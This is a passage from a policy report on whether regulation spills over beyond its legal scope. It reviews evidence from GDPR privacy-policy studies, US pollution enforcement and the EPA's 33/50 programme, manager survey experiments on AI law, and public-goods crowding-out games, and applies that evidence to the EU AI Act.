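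Most of the change came from less popular websites. About 2.4% fewer websites contacted the services of Google, the largest third party, after the law, but its competitors lost more, so its market share rose by 0.27 percentage points from 29.7%. Its share rose by 1.4 points from 39.4% in visitor statistics but fell by 1.1 points from 75.8% in video players. Peukert and colleagues suggest that websites worried about liability preferred a supplier that could afford lawyers, and that Google could ask for consent once to cover many products. A business that needs a compliant AI model has a similar reason to buy from the biggest developers.

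### One privacy policy or two

The usual explanation for such changes is the Brussels effect, in which firms apply EU rules worldwide because keeping one standard is cheaper than keeping two. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term. In an older version of the idea, carmakers are said to have built cars for the whole United States to California's strict emission limits. Google and Facebook seemed to confirm the theory in spring 2018, when they rewrote their privacy policies for the GDPR and applied the new texts to users everywhere.

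The theory does not fit the websites in the last row of the table well. A firm with no customers in Europe has no European version of its site, so it saves nothing by merging versions. Some of those sites may belong to international groups that set one policy for all their websites. For the others, the short-lived drop looks more like the result of firms being cautious about an unfamiliar law, then relaxing as months passed without fines.

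Firms with customers on both continents offer a better test, and two studies of their privacy policies reached nearly opposite conclusions. For the first, *Filling the Void* (2024), New York University law professors Marotta-Wurgler and Davis hand-coded the policies that 177 firms showed to American and European visitors before and after the law. They found that 75% of the firms used the same policy for both, which they consider consistent with the cost of running two standards. They found no support for another explanation, that firms feared a fine for applying their American policy to a European.

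In *Catching Spills*, an NYU Law interview, Marotta-Wurgler explains that firms were more likely to extend terms to Americans when the terms were cheaper. However, the strongest predictor of spillover was whether the firm had an office in the EU. Marotta-Wurgler suggests that European staff tell their American colleagues that the law matters, and that in-house lawyers talk to each other. This resembles the earlier argument that a law strengthens people inside a firm who already want more precautions, except that here the persuasion is between colleagues in different countries.

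The second study, by the legal scholar Frankenreiter, appeared first as a draft, *The Missing "California Effect" in Data Privacy Law*, and then in a longer version, *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022). It follows the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these sites, 357 were among the most visited in the United States, and the others were popular in Germany and the UK. American policies grew by 17% between April and July 2018, far faster than at any other time, while European policies grew by 60%. Of the American sites, 37% added no new text.

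Longer policies do not necessarily give users more rights, so Frankenreiter also had coders check the policies of 150 randomly sampled American sites by hand. They looked for nine things the GDPR requires, such as a right to have data deleted, and noted whether American users got them too.

| Sites and users, October 2018 | Average score out of 9 | Sites meeting more than half the items |
|---|---|---|
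| European sites (96) | 6.13 | 76% |
| American sites, for European users (150) | 2.98 | 35% |
| American sites, for American users (150) | 1.23 | 7% |

American sites gave users in Europe more than twice as many of the listed protections as users at home, and 58 of the 150 sites openly favoured Europeans. Frankenreiter also found some spillover. In October, 44 sites gave Americans more protection than in April, while 10 gave them less. Most of the sites that strengthened their policies for anyone took steps to limit at least some of the new rights to Europeans.

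### Why the two studies differ

The two studies' results are more similar than their conclusions. If 58 of 150 sites favoured Europeans, then the other 92, or 61%, treated Europeans and Americans alike, which is not far from the 75% that Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found. But many of those 92 did so by promising little to anyone. The 75% is therefore not a rate of spillover, since a firm with a single worldwide policy may have either applied the GDPR everywhere or ignored it everywhere. Davis notes in the NYU interview that firms did not comply perfectly even in Europe.

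A single policy can also set different standards for different users. Frankenreiter's example is Envato, an online marketplace for design work, which showed every visitor the same policy. One clause gave the rights to erase or transfer data only to people in the European Economic Area. Comparing the texts shown to Europeans and Americans would therefore miss this difference in rights.

The samples also differ. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis compared the American-facing and European-facing websites of the same firms, so those firms had a reason to think about European law. Frankenreiter's sample of popular American sites includes some with little business in Europe. Frankenreiter also examined the 67 services in the sample that ran a separate website for Europeans, and found that 33 of them added clearly more new text to the European policy. Those services had already paid for two websites, so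 giving each its own policy cost them little.

Neither study could observe what firms did with the data. Facebook's global policy of April 2018 stated that it would use face recognition only if users turned it on. According to a US government complaint that Frankenreiter cites, this was true in the EU, but the feature was on by default for many US users. A comparison of policies would have counted the opt-in promise as a precaution that spread. Facebook's handling of face recognition contributed to its $5 billion settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019.

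Studies of privacy policies can also miss spillover. Frankenreiter points out that a firm can easily limit a right to Europeans by turning down requests from others, but that limiting a change to the website's design is harder. If a site removes an advertising tool from its homepage, all visitors benefit, and the privacy policy may not change. This would explain why Peukert and colleagues found a change in websites that a study of policies would not detect. But that change was small and mostly temporary, so it does not outweigh the weak results in Frankenreiter's study.

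The authors also disagree about cost, and here some simple arithmetic helps. Suppose a stricter standard costs a firm *c* per customer each year, the firm has *n* customers outside the EU, and a separate European version costs *D* a year to run. Applying the European standard to everyone is cheaper if

*n* × *c* < *D*

If an American site loses €0.50 a year in advertising for each visitor it stops tracking, and a separate version for Europeans costs €2 million a year, applying European rules to everyone is cheaper only when the site has fewer than 4 million visitors outside Europe. Large sites should therefore be the most likely to run separate versions.

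Frankenreiter found that, among the 70 American sites that strengthened their policies, those with more visitors were significantly more likely to treat Americans and Europeans alike, while the share of visitors from Europe made no significant difference. Dating and adult sites were especially likely to extend European privacy rights to Americans, presumably because their customers care about secrecy. Frankenreiter concludes that firms mostly extended the rights to please customers, or perhaps to persuade American politicians that no new privacy law was needed, which would be a form of political substitution. However, the sample is small and includes only popular sites, which could all be large enough to make separate versions for Americans and Europeans profitable.

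The two findings on cost are compatible. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found that cheap terms spread more than expensive ones, so *c* helps explain which precautions spread. Frankenreiter found that firm size did not have the effect expected from cost, so cost poorly explains which firms spread them.

Precautions do not always spread, even when extending them would take almost no effort. Brackin (2026), in *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier*, examined the privacy policies of 123 large companies for practices described specifically only in a section for one region, such as "California Residents". For example, a company might sell personal data from all its users but say so clearly only in that section, so a reader in Ohio who skips it would not find out. Brackin found possible cases at 77 companies, or 54 on a stricter count. California's law does not require a separate section, and putting the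 sentence in the main text would take no extra effort. Companies may prefer not to tell people more than they must. Brackin chose the companies by hand and did not test whether readers skip such sections, so the study shows that the pattern exists among large companies but not how common it is elsewhere.

Firms can also withdraw a precaution later. In 2018, Airbnb's American policy let any user ask the company to erase their data. In January 2019 the company limited this right to users "in certain jurisdictions". *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) criticises scholars who read compliance outside Europe as approval of European values, when firms may only be managing legal risk. If they are, we should expect them to keep precautions for about as long as the risk lasts.

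### Conditions for a Brussels effect in AI

Bradford lists five conditions for a Brussels effect. The market must be too big for firms to abandon, and its regulators must be able to enforce their rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, and they must apply to something that cannot easily move to another country, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, the product or practice must be indivisible, meaning splitting it between markets is impossible or too expensive.

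In August 2022, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied this theory to the proposed AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI. They tentatively forecast that parts of the Act would spread through firms' own choices and other countries' laws. They considered the first route particularly likely for large American technology companies with high-risk systems. That forecast remains untested because the high-risk duties do not apply yet, so no company has had to decide whether a hiring tool built to meet the Act's requirements in France should also be sold in Texas.

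Some of the conditions still seem to favor the EU. It has nearly 450 million inhabitants, and the Act covers AI systems used there wherever the provider is based, so a developer cannot avoid it by moving its headquarters. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025), a comparison of AI rules in four regions, repeats the prediction that the size of the market could make the Act a de facto global standard. It also raises doubts about whether authorities in so many member states can coordinate enforcement. The July postponement, which lawmakers blamed partly on unready national authorities, strengthens those doubts. The same amendment also reduces the number of products for which EU rules will be stricter than other countries'.

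Firms can confine some AI precautions to one market more easily than others. Suppose a firm sells a hiring tool in Germany and Canada. For Germany, it spends €300,000 testing the model for bias and pays people €2 for each rejection they review. If both countries use the same model, the test also covers the Canadian version at almost no extra cost. Reviewing a million Canadian rejections a year would cost €2 million, while a setting that switches off the review outside the EU might cost €50,000. On cost alone, the firm would use the tested model in both countries and review rejections only in Germany. Canadian applicants benefit from the test only to the extent that they resemble the German applicants in its data.

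We should expect changes to a model to spread much further than duties that recur with each user, such as human review or answering complaints. Notices and labels fall in between. A company can show them everywhere at almost no cost, but it can just as easily switch them off by country, and Brackin's findings suggest that some will.

Contracts could also spread the Act's requirements. Okoro and Radeljić describe African suppliers that must answer a European customer's questionnaire to keep a contract. These suppliers have little reason to ask whether one standard is cheaper than two. But the questionnaire covers only the product that the European customer buys, and the suppliers are free to sell another version at home.

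### Separate versions and withheld products

Firms have treated Europe differently from other markets in several ways, including separate policies and different default settings. Frankenreiter notes that Amazon gave American, British and German customers essentially the same privacy information until 22 May 2018, when it changed only the European texts. The new texts suggested that Amazon had stopped tracking e-mails in Europe. In April 2018, WhatsApp posted a new policy on its German website but kept its 2016 policy in the United States. Facebook offered face recognition in both markets with different default settings. Of these cases, this is the closest to AI regulation because the feature was itself an AI system.

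A firm can also keep a product out of Europe. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in about 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, after the Irish data-protection regulator said it had not received enough information. In June 2024, Apple announced it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its package of AI features, from the EU that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025.

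Such delays disadvantage Europeans and also limit spillover. Bradford's theory assumes that a firm will sell in Europe under European rules and then choose what to do elsewhere. A firm that stays out takes no European precautions that could spread, so users in other countries get the product as it would have been without the law. A delay has the same effect until it ends. By then the product has been on sale elsewhere for months, and changing it for those users means removing something they have or rebuilding what already works.

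These cases involve data protection and competition law, and none resulted from the AI Act's high-risk rules. Companies that publicly complain about regulation may also overstate its role in a delay. Still, the cases show that firms can treat Europe separately even when the product is AI.

Meta's case fits the theory least well, because a trained model seems hard to divide between markets. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It objected mainly that it was unclear whether data-protection law allowed it to train on Europeans' posts. Two months later it published the models for anyone to download, but the licence gave no rights in the multimodal versions to people living in the EU or companies based there. Europeans could still use products that others had built on them. Training a second model for Europe would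 probably have been expensive, so the theory implies that Meta should have moved towards one European standard for everyone. Instead, it excluded EU users from the licence and released the same models to everyone else.

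## Pollution rules and factories that did more than required

Researchers can read what a firm promises in its privacy policy, but they often cannot see whether it keeps the promise. Pollution is easier to study because factories measure it. In the United States, a large mill that releases wastewater into a river must report every month how much it releases, and its permit sets a limit. Researchers can see how far below the limit each mill stays and whether that margin changes when enforcement does.

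### A fine on one mill and discharges at others

Shimshack and Ward (2007), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, followed 251 large pulp and paper mills in 28 states for 168 months between 1990 and 2004. They looked at two pollutants that nearly all mills produce: suspended solids and organic waste, which uses up the oxygen in a river as it decays.

Most mills stayed far below their limits. The average mill released 38% of the organic waste and 31% of the solids that its permit allowed, and about one mill in a hundred broke a limit in a typical month. Under a simple theory of deterrence, a fine should affect only the few mills above their limits, and those mills should cut back only enough to comply.

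States imposed only 39 fines for these pollutants over the whole period, with a median of $9,000. Yet in the year after a state fined one mill, the other mills in that state released about 6% less organic waste and 8% fewer solids. Mills that were already clean also cut back. Among mills ranked from cleanest to dirtiest by organic waste, those at the 25th percentile released about 17% of their limit, and this fell by 2.6 percentage points after a fine elsewhere in the state. Those at the 90th percentile released about 75% of their limit, and this fell by 4.1 points.

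Two checks support the result. When Shimshack and Ward compared the year before a fine with the year after, leaving out the fined mill, discharges had fallen by 5% and 10%. When they shuffled the fines at random among the mills, the effect disappeared, so a national trend that coincided with the fines probably did not cause it. The mills report their own discharges, but employees who falsify a report can go to prison, and reported discharges did not differ detectably when inspectors took samples.

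A mill at 40% of its limit still worries about fines, partly because discharges vary by accident. Mills clean their wastewater with microorganisms that are sensitive to temperature and acidity, often in outdoor basins, so a normally clean mill can discharge far more than usual in some months. About half of the violations for organic waste came from mills that typically released less than half their limit.

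A mill that aims lower gets a bigger safety margin. Let *P* be the chance that the state fines a violation, *z* the discharge the mill aims for, and *F*(*z*) the average fine it would pay if the state punished every violation. The mill then expects to pay *P* × *F*(*z*), and aiming one unit lower saves it about

*P* × *F*′(*z*)

where *F*′(*z*) is the rate at which the average fine rises with the target. A fine on a neighbour leads managers to revise *P* upwards, so extra cleaning becomes worth more at every mill that could exceed its limit by accident. Shimshack and Ward estimated this risk from each mill's own unexplained ups and downs. For organic waste, mills at higher risk responded more to a neighbour's fine, as the theory predicts.

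The fines look too small to explain the response. The study's counts imply roughly one fine for every 15 months that a mill spent in violation, or about $2,150 per month of violation. Shimshack and Ward suggest that managers also take a fine as a warning that the state is willing to be tough and that heavier penalties could follow. Shimshack and Ward (2005) had already estimated that one more fine cuts a state's violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year, though the effect fades quickly after 12 months.

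The second reason is that the same treatment process removes both organic waste and solids, so a mill that improves its treatment to avoid breaking the limit on organic waste also releases less solid matter. The data fit this explanation. Solids fell more at mills with a high risk of exceeding the limit on organic waste, while the risk of exceeding the limit on solids made no detectable difference.

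All of this is over-compliance, because the law limited both pollutants at every mill. The study therefore cannot show whether enforcement changes what factories do about unregulated substances. But the same treatment would also remove an unregulated pollutant if the microorganisms could digest it, much as a test of a shared AI model covers every product built on it.

### From air to water

A cleaning process can also move pollution somewhere else. Some power plants reduce smokestack pollution by spraying the exhaust with water and chemicals. This leaves a liquid waste, which one plant in Pennsylvania dumped in a nearby river.

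In *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution*, Gibson (2019) measured how common such shifts are. Under the Clean Air Act, if a monitor records too much of certain pollutants, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) declares the whole county in violation, and the state must reduce the pollution. Gibson studied the rules on airborne particles, such as dust and soot. States acted mainly against plants within about a kilometre of the monitor that recorded the violation, so Gibson counted only those plants as regulated.

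The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which large plants must report their yearly releases of several hundred chemicals to air, water and land. Regulated plants cut their particle releases to air by 38% but increased their releases to water by 105%. The Clean Water Act's list of priority pollutants has 126 chemicals and the register has 689, so the law did not cover many of the releases to water. In this report's terms, the air rule had a large direct effect on air releases and a negative spillover to water.

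The 105% rise in water releases is smaller in pounds than the fall in air releases, because plants release about six times as much to the air as to water. A plant that released 600 pounds to the air and 100 to water would, after the changes above, release 372 to the air and 205 to water. Its total would fall by 123 pounds, compared with 228 pounds for air alone. Gibson did not try to settle whether the added water pollution does more harm than the cleaner air does good, which depends on the chemicals and on who lives nearby.

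Pollution also moved between factories. When the rules tightened for one plant, air releases rose by 11% at the same firm's plants in counties that met the standard. Gibson's 2016 draft of *Regulation-induced pollution substitution* estimated the increase at 13%. By the draft's calculation, an average firm's regulated plants cut air releases by 4,772 pounds and its 21 other plants added 2,740, which cancelled 57% of the cut. With the published 11% and the draft's other numbers, the other plants would cancel about half.

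Soliman's *Intrafirm Leakage* found a stronger effect under the Clean Air Act's ozone rules. In firms that owned both regulated and unregulated plants, higher emissions at the unregulated plants and the relocation of plants out of regulated areas together fully offset the reductions.

Studies that use other plants of the same firms as a comparison group therefore overstate the law's direct effect.

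Gibson's result on water is less secure than the mill study's result. Plants usually estimate their toxic releases from engineering models rather than measuring them directly. Earlier studies of steel and chemical plants found no shift from air to water. Gibson argues that they missed it because they counted every plant in a violating county as regulated, which mixed the few plants that faced new demands with many that did not. Gibson also found no shift when counting plants that way.

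That supports the explanation, but it also means the result depends on where Gibson drew the line around the monitors. At some other distances, the estimate still points to more water pollution but is no longer statistically significant. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its exact size.

### The 33/50 programme

The mills and Gibson's plants had made no promises, but in 1991 the EPA launched its first voluntary programme, 33/50. It invited companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. The EPA offered certificates, public recognition and some technical advice. A company could decline, drop out or miss its target without penalty.

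Nearly 1,300 companies joined the EPA's voluntary programme to cut releases. They were about 13% of those eligible, and their plants had produced more than 60% of the releases in 1988. EPA (1999) reported that releases fell by 55% between 1988 and 1995 and that the programme met its final goal a year early. But of the 779 companies whose pledges the agency could check, 186 missed them, and those 186 companies' releases rose by 1% between 1990 and 1995.

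The headline figure counts all changes after 1988 as effects of the programme. The agency's own data allow three cumulative corrections.

| Calculation | Fall in releases | Million pounds |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 chemicals, 1988 to 1995 | 55% | 824 |
| Count from 1990, the last year before the programme | 47% | 593 |
| Leave out two chemicals that the law was phasing out | 40% | 433 |
| Subtract the fall in toxic chemicals outside the programme | 15 points | 160 |

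The first correction removes reductions that companies made before they were invited to take part. The second removes reductions in releases of carbon tetrachloride and 1,1,1-trichloroethane, which damage the ozone layer. Releases of the two fell by 86% between 1990 and 1995, but these reductions were not voluntary, because the United States banned production of both chemicals from January 1996 under an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol.

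The third correction compares the target chemicals with the others on the register, whose releases fell by 25% in the same years without any programme. If the 15 remaining target chemicals would have fallen equally fast without the programme, it accounts for the other 15 percentage points of their reduction, or about a fifth of the headline reduction in pounds. The assumption is reasonable because the two groups had fallen at similar rates in the two years before the programme, by 16% for the 15 chemicals and 14% for the others.

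Even the 160 million pounds may include reductions with other causes. Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, point out that 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act also classed the target chemicals as hazardous air pollutants. Companies could expect binding standards for them later in the decade or soon after, and some probably cut releases early for that reason. The programme's count also left out chemicals that a plant sent away for recycling, so a company could meet its pledge by recycling more without using less.

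In 1996, after the programme ended, releases of the 17 chemicals fell by another 11%, while releases of the other chemicals barely changed. Companies may have kept up habits they learned in the programme, or the reductions may have had little to do with it from the start.

### Participants and non-participants

Between 1990 and 1995, companies that joined the programme cut their releases of the 17 chemicals by 55%, while those that did not cut theirs by 36%. But participants had already been cutting faster. The agency's figures convert to the following yearly rates.

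| | Yearly fall, 1988–90 | Yearly fall, 1990–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10.8% | 14.6% |
| Non-participants | 3.6% | 8.5% |

Both groups sped up after 1990, and the non-participants sped up slightly more. If we assume the groups would have sped up equally without the programme, it had about zero effect on participants. This estimate may be too low, because the EPA made its technical information available to everyone and non-participants may have copied what participants did.

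The published evaluations disagree along similar lines. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied the chemical industry, corrected for differences between companies that joined and those that did not, and found that participation significantly reduced releases. In 2007 Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna (a different Khanna) examined more industries and found that the effect disappeared once they allowed for earlier reductions and for changes that affected all companies in a given year. The table above shows why those two adjustments matter.

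A 2006 study by Gamper-Rabindran excluded the two ozone-depleting chemicals and examined industries separately. According to Bi and Khanna, it found significant reductions in some industries but not in others, and the results differed between air and other release routes. An average over all industries can hide these differences.

Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, also allowed for year-by-year changes but still found that participation reduced pollution in their sample of 319 manufacturing companies. So the choice of method does not fully explain the disagreement, and the choice of companies probably matters too.

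Bi and Khanna later looked at individual plants. A company counted as a participant even if only one of its plants took part, and they found that only 1,033 of the 5,832 plants owned by participating companies had made a commitment. Across 12,463 plants, those that took part cut their releases at a yearly rate 35% higher than those that did not. The effect came from plants that joined in 1991, while later joiners did not significantly reduce their releases. The published version, *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012), confirms the faster reductions and reports a weaker effect when participation is measured by company.

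Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, reached the opposite conclusion from data on 2,034 plants owned by 197 participating companies. Plants that had committed to the programme did not reduce their releases more than the companies' other plants. However, a company might have met its pledge by cutting releases at any of its plants. In that case, the comparison plants were also responding to the programme, and the study would miss an effect that companies spread across all their sites.

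Together, the evaluations suggest that the programme caused perhaps a fifth of the headline reduction, and possibly none of it. The lower end is more plausible for companies that joined late, and the upper end for the first companies the EPA invited, which were the largest polluters.

Innes and Sam found that companies joined partly because they expected fewer inspections and enforcement actions. They also found that participants did face fewer of both afterward, although the EPA had promised that participation would not affect how it treated a company. Vidovic and Khanna cite two earlier studies in which plants that had faced more inspections or penalties under the Clean Air Act were more likely to take part.

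If this is right, mandatory law produced part of the voluntary effort, because companies cut chemicals that the law did not yet limit in order to get more lenient enforcement on those it did. But a plant that expects fewer inspections may take less care with its regulated pollutants. A fall in the 17 chemicals would not by itself show whether this happened under 33/50.

### Why AI is harder to measure

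Over-compliance is harder to measure for AI developers than for factories. A mill's pollution limit and its discharge are measured in the same unit, so its over-compliance is the difference between the two. A developer's caution has no such unit, since hours of testing and numbers of audits can both rise without making a system safer. The pollution studies also measured something close to the harm itself, whereas most data on AI precautions describe effort.

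Correcting the 33/50 figures took records from before the programme and records on chemicals outside it. Both existed because the law had required plants to report their releases since the late 1980s, whether or not any rule limited those releases. AI companies have no comparable duty to record how much they tested each product before a law took effect. If an AI company now pledges to test its models and later reports more testing, as happened after the pledges the White House obtained, outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase came from a trend already under way.

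A shift like the one from air to water pollution would be even harder to detect in AI safety. Gibson could detect it because plants had to report what they released into water as well as into the air. If a firm moves its testers from an unregulated chatbot to a regulated hiring tool, it reports on the hiring tool at most. California's requirement to report critical safety incidents is the closest equivalent to a record of pollution releases, but it covers only the largest developers and the most serious failures.

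Shimshack and Ward could detect a change of a few percent because they had more than 30,000 monthly reports for each pollutant, far more than a handful of frontier developers could supply. The mills also responded to actual fines on neighbouring mills, under permit rules that had existed for years. The European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so AI firms have had little time to learn how strictly it will enforce the rules.

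## Experiments with managers and with required minimum effort

The pollution studies had to estimate what factories would have done without a rule, but experiments can observe behavior without a rule directly in a control group. Two kinds of experiment are relevant to spillover. In one, researchers tell managers about AI rules and ask what they would do. In the other, players in a laboratory game must give a minimum amount to a common fund, and researchers record how much more they give.

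### Managers who read about AI rules

*Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment with American managers. The same four researchers describe the design and effect sizes in detail in an earlier draft, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019). In August 2019 they surveyed 1,245 managers at healthcare, retail and transport businesses with at least 50 employees. The survey took the average manager about seven minutes.

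Every manager read a short passage about the spread of AI, and chance decided how it ended. For the control group, it ended by advising managers to think about safety, privacy, biased data and the transparency of algorithms, without mentioning any law. The other managers read about one of four kinds of regulation:

- General AI law: a new Algorithmic Accountability Act would make firms disclose how they developed their AI systems and report the systems' effects on safety, fairness and privacy to a government agency.
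- Agency rules: healthcare managers read that the Food and Drug Administration planned to approve AI products before sale, and retail managers that the Federal Trade Commission would probably make them assess and disclose their systems' effects. Transport managers read that their regulator wanted to remove barriers to self-driving vehicles.
- Existing law: negligence, employment and civil rights law already applied to firms that use AI.
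- Data privacy law: the California Consumer Privacy Act would make firms disclose how they use and store personal data.

Managers then rated the importance of several ethical issues on a five-point scale, divided an imaginary AI budget among six purposes, and estimated how many of their business processes would adopt AI in the following year. The table shows how each group's answers differed from the control group's. A dagger marks differences significant at the 5% level.

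| Managers read about | Concern for safety | Concern for transparency | Budget share for AI strategy | Processes adopting AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI law | +0.24† | +0.04 | +3.0 points† | −0.55† |
| Agency rules | +0.30† | +0.22† | +2.2 points | −0.39 |
| Existing law | +0.25† | +0.16 | +2.7 points | −0.62† |
| Data privacy law | +0.19† | +0.16 | +0.4 points | −0.44† |

The two concern columns are in standard deviations of an underlying level of concern, which the researchers inferred from the ratings. A shift of 0.25 is modest. For example, it would raise the share of a group rating safety "very important" from 30% to about 39%.

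On average, managers gave about 15% of the budget to AI strategy, so three more points is a sizeable increase. The total budget did not change significantly, and the money came mostly from spending on training employees to use AI and on buying AI software. Managers planned to adopt AI in 3.4 processes on average. The general AI law reduced planned adoption by 16%, and the reminder of existing law reduced it by 18%. Planned adoption fell significantly only in firms with revenue below $10 million.

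The safety result is the most consistent, but the four estimates are not independent because they all use the same control group of about 240 managers. If those managers happened to be unusually relaxed about safety, all four estimates would be too high.

The managers also may not have been responding to legal duties. Transport managers who read that their regulator preferred voluntary guidance showed the largest rise in concern for safety of any industry group, at 0.57. That figure is imprecise because the group had only about 50 managers, but a rise is odd if managers were calculating what the law would demand of them. The reminder of existing law described no new duty, yet it reduced planned adoption at least as much as the new Act did. Lee and colleagues suggest that managers did not have existing law in mind until they read about it. If so, part of the effect comes from attention and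 could fade when managers stop thinking about the law.

### What intentions can show about spillover

The survey questions were about AI in the whole business and did not separate uses that a law would cover from those it would not. The additional concern for safety could therefore be entirely about regulated uses, which would make it evidence of a direct effect rather than spillover.

Managers who read about data privacy law also became more concerned about safety and accidents, which the passage did not mention. This hints at spillover, because concern about risks outside a law could lead managers to take precautions that no law requires. But reading about a law did not always raise concern about the risks it covered. Managers who read about the general AI law, which explicitly covered privacy, rated privacy no higher than the control group did, and those in retail rated it lower.

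A manager who calls safety "very important" in a survey has also not committed to paying for a test. The budget question could not show such a commitment either, because none of its six categories was for safety. "AI strategy" meant a plan that fits the company's overall business strategy, and such a plan might include safety reviews or only legal advice. Training employees to use AI can be a precaution, and the AI Act now requires firms to help staff understand the technology. A manager who cuts training to pay for strategy may therefore make the firm's AI less safe. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?*, a summary by the researchers, acknowledges that the findings concern intent rather than behaviour.

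The fall in planned adoption is similarly ambiguous. If managers drop a customer chatbot because they have read about a law on hiring tools, the law has affected a system it does not cover. The chatbot can no longer harm anyone, but the managers have not adopted any precautions. If they drop the hiring tool instead, the law has affected only a system it covers.

The experiment also predates all of today's AI laws. Managers in the general-law group read that the Algorithmic Accountability Act would probably take effect in 2020. Larsen and Lee (March 2022), in *AI Ethics, Regulation & Firm Implications*, still described the act as a stalled bill that its sponsors had just reintroduced, and the EU's AI Act as a proposal. The managers were reacting to a paragraph about a possible law and had no inspector, deadline or technical standard to consider. Real laws also give firms years to look for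 the cheapest way to comply. The results are better evidence of how managers first react to news of a law than of what firms do once it binds them.

### Employees who cite the law

Studies have found that people who work on AI safety and ethics in companies cite present and expected laws when they argue for funding. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* reviews 161 such studies from 2019 to August 2025, and more than 120 of them mention that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development. Employees also argue that better tools make the work less laborious, that it protects the company's reputation and long-term profit, and that customers ask for it. The legal argument works particularly well in companies that already have strong legal and compliance departments.

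This is good evidence of motive but not of spillover, because the company might have paid for the work anyway, or the work might have been on regulated uses. Interviews rarely show whether either is true. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments.

Employees often present safety work as a condition for selling in a regulated market, but a finance director can answer that a delivery chatbot isn't sold in one. An expected law is more useful to employees in this case because its exact scope is still unknown. Any spillover that depends on this uncertainty may shrink once the legislature settles the scope.

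Some of the studies suggest that legal pressure widens people's attention. European practitioners were consistently more aware of responsible AI than others, and often credited EU rules, especially the GDPR, which is not a law about AI. However, they mostly had privacy and security in mind. In the four studies that compared how practitioners rank ethical concerns, privacy always came first, while the rankings of fairness and transparency varied. In the earlier studies, practitioners who raised privacy because of the GDPR or California's law were usually thinking of software in general rather than AI. So attention stayed close to the subject of the law and did not automatically carry over to a new technology. Binding law isn't the only possible cause of awareness, since Australian practitioners learned about these issues from their government's voluntary AI ethics principles.

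In finance, recruitment and healthcare, where law already applies, companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely gave anyone the expertise or support to do it. The review calls the general danger "symbolic compliance", meaning that a company sets up committees and forms that satisfy a regulator without changing its decisions. If a company extended such paperwork to an unregulated chatbot, researchers who asked in interviews only whether the company had a review process would count this as spillover.

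### How far forced giving replaces voluntary giving

In laboratory games, players make choices with real money, although the sums are small and the subject is not AI. In the basic game, three players might start with €10 each. Every euro a player puts into a common fund grows to €1.50, which the three share equally, so the giver gets back 50 cents. If everyone gives everything, each ends up with €15. If one player gives nothing and the other two give everything, the first ends up with €20 and the others with €10 each. Safety is similar when one company's accident damages public trust in its competitors, because they all benefit from precautions that only one pays for.

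Suppose each player would give €4 without any rule, and the organiser starts taking €2 from each player for the fund. If players still add €4, the total rises to €6 each and the rule displaces nothing. If they add only €2, the total stays at €4 and the rule has displaced voluntary giving one for one. This is substitution, which economists call crowding out. Anything players add to the same fund is a form of over-compliance, so the game can show whether a requirement increases total giving, but not whether players become more generous where the rule does not apply.

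Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, ran a version of this game with 108 economics students. They played 20 rounds in groups of three, changing groups every four rounds, and each had seven tokens per round. Andreoni set the payoffs so that purely self-interested players would each give three tokens and earn 61 cents. If all three gave six, each would earn $1.09, but each could then earn more by giving less. In the version with a rule, every player had to give two tokens and chose how many of the other five to add. Self-interested players would still give three tokens each, so the rule should have cut voluntary giving from three to one.

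Players gave 2.78 tokens on average without the rule and 3.35 with it, including the compulsory two. The rule therefore raised giving by 0.57 tokens and displaced 1.43 tokens of voluntary giving, or 71.5% of the amount it required. In the last round with each group, when players had no further dealings with their partners, it displaced 84%.

Part of the increase was automatic. Without the rule, about 9% of choices were to give nothing and 7% to give one token. Raising these to two would increase the average by about 0.25 tokens even if nobody else changed. The rest came from players becoming more cooperative. Players gave four or more tokens in 39% of their choices with the rule and 26% without it. Andreoni attributes this to generous people's dislike of being exploited, since a rule that binds everyone guarantees that the others will give something too. A careful AI developer might welcome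 a law on its competitors for the same reason.

Later experiments found even more displacement. *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods* (Chan, Godby and colleagues, 1998) tested two sizes of compulsory gift and changed the groups every round. The results were consistent with complete displacement in two of the three comparisons, but not in the one closest to Andreoni's design. *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis* (Sutter and Weck-Hannemann, 2004) repeated Andreoni's conditions and found almost complete displacement.

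Estimates from actual charities are lower. Andreoni cites studies in which government grants displaced private donations equal to 5% to 28% of the grants' value. But a natural disaster, for example, makes both governments and donors give more to the Red Cross, which hides displacement. NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* describes an early paper by Abigail Payne that allowed for this and put displacement at about 50%.

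Andreoni's rule and California's frontier law both required something that many were already doing. Without the rule, players gave nearly three tokens, more than the two it required, much as the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks. The game's results suggest that such a rule increases effort by less than the amount it requires, and that much of the increase comes from those who were doing least.

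### Minimums that raise giving

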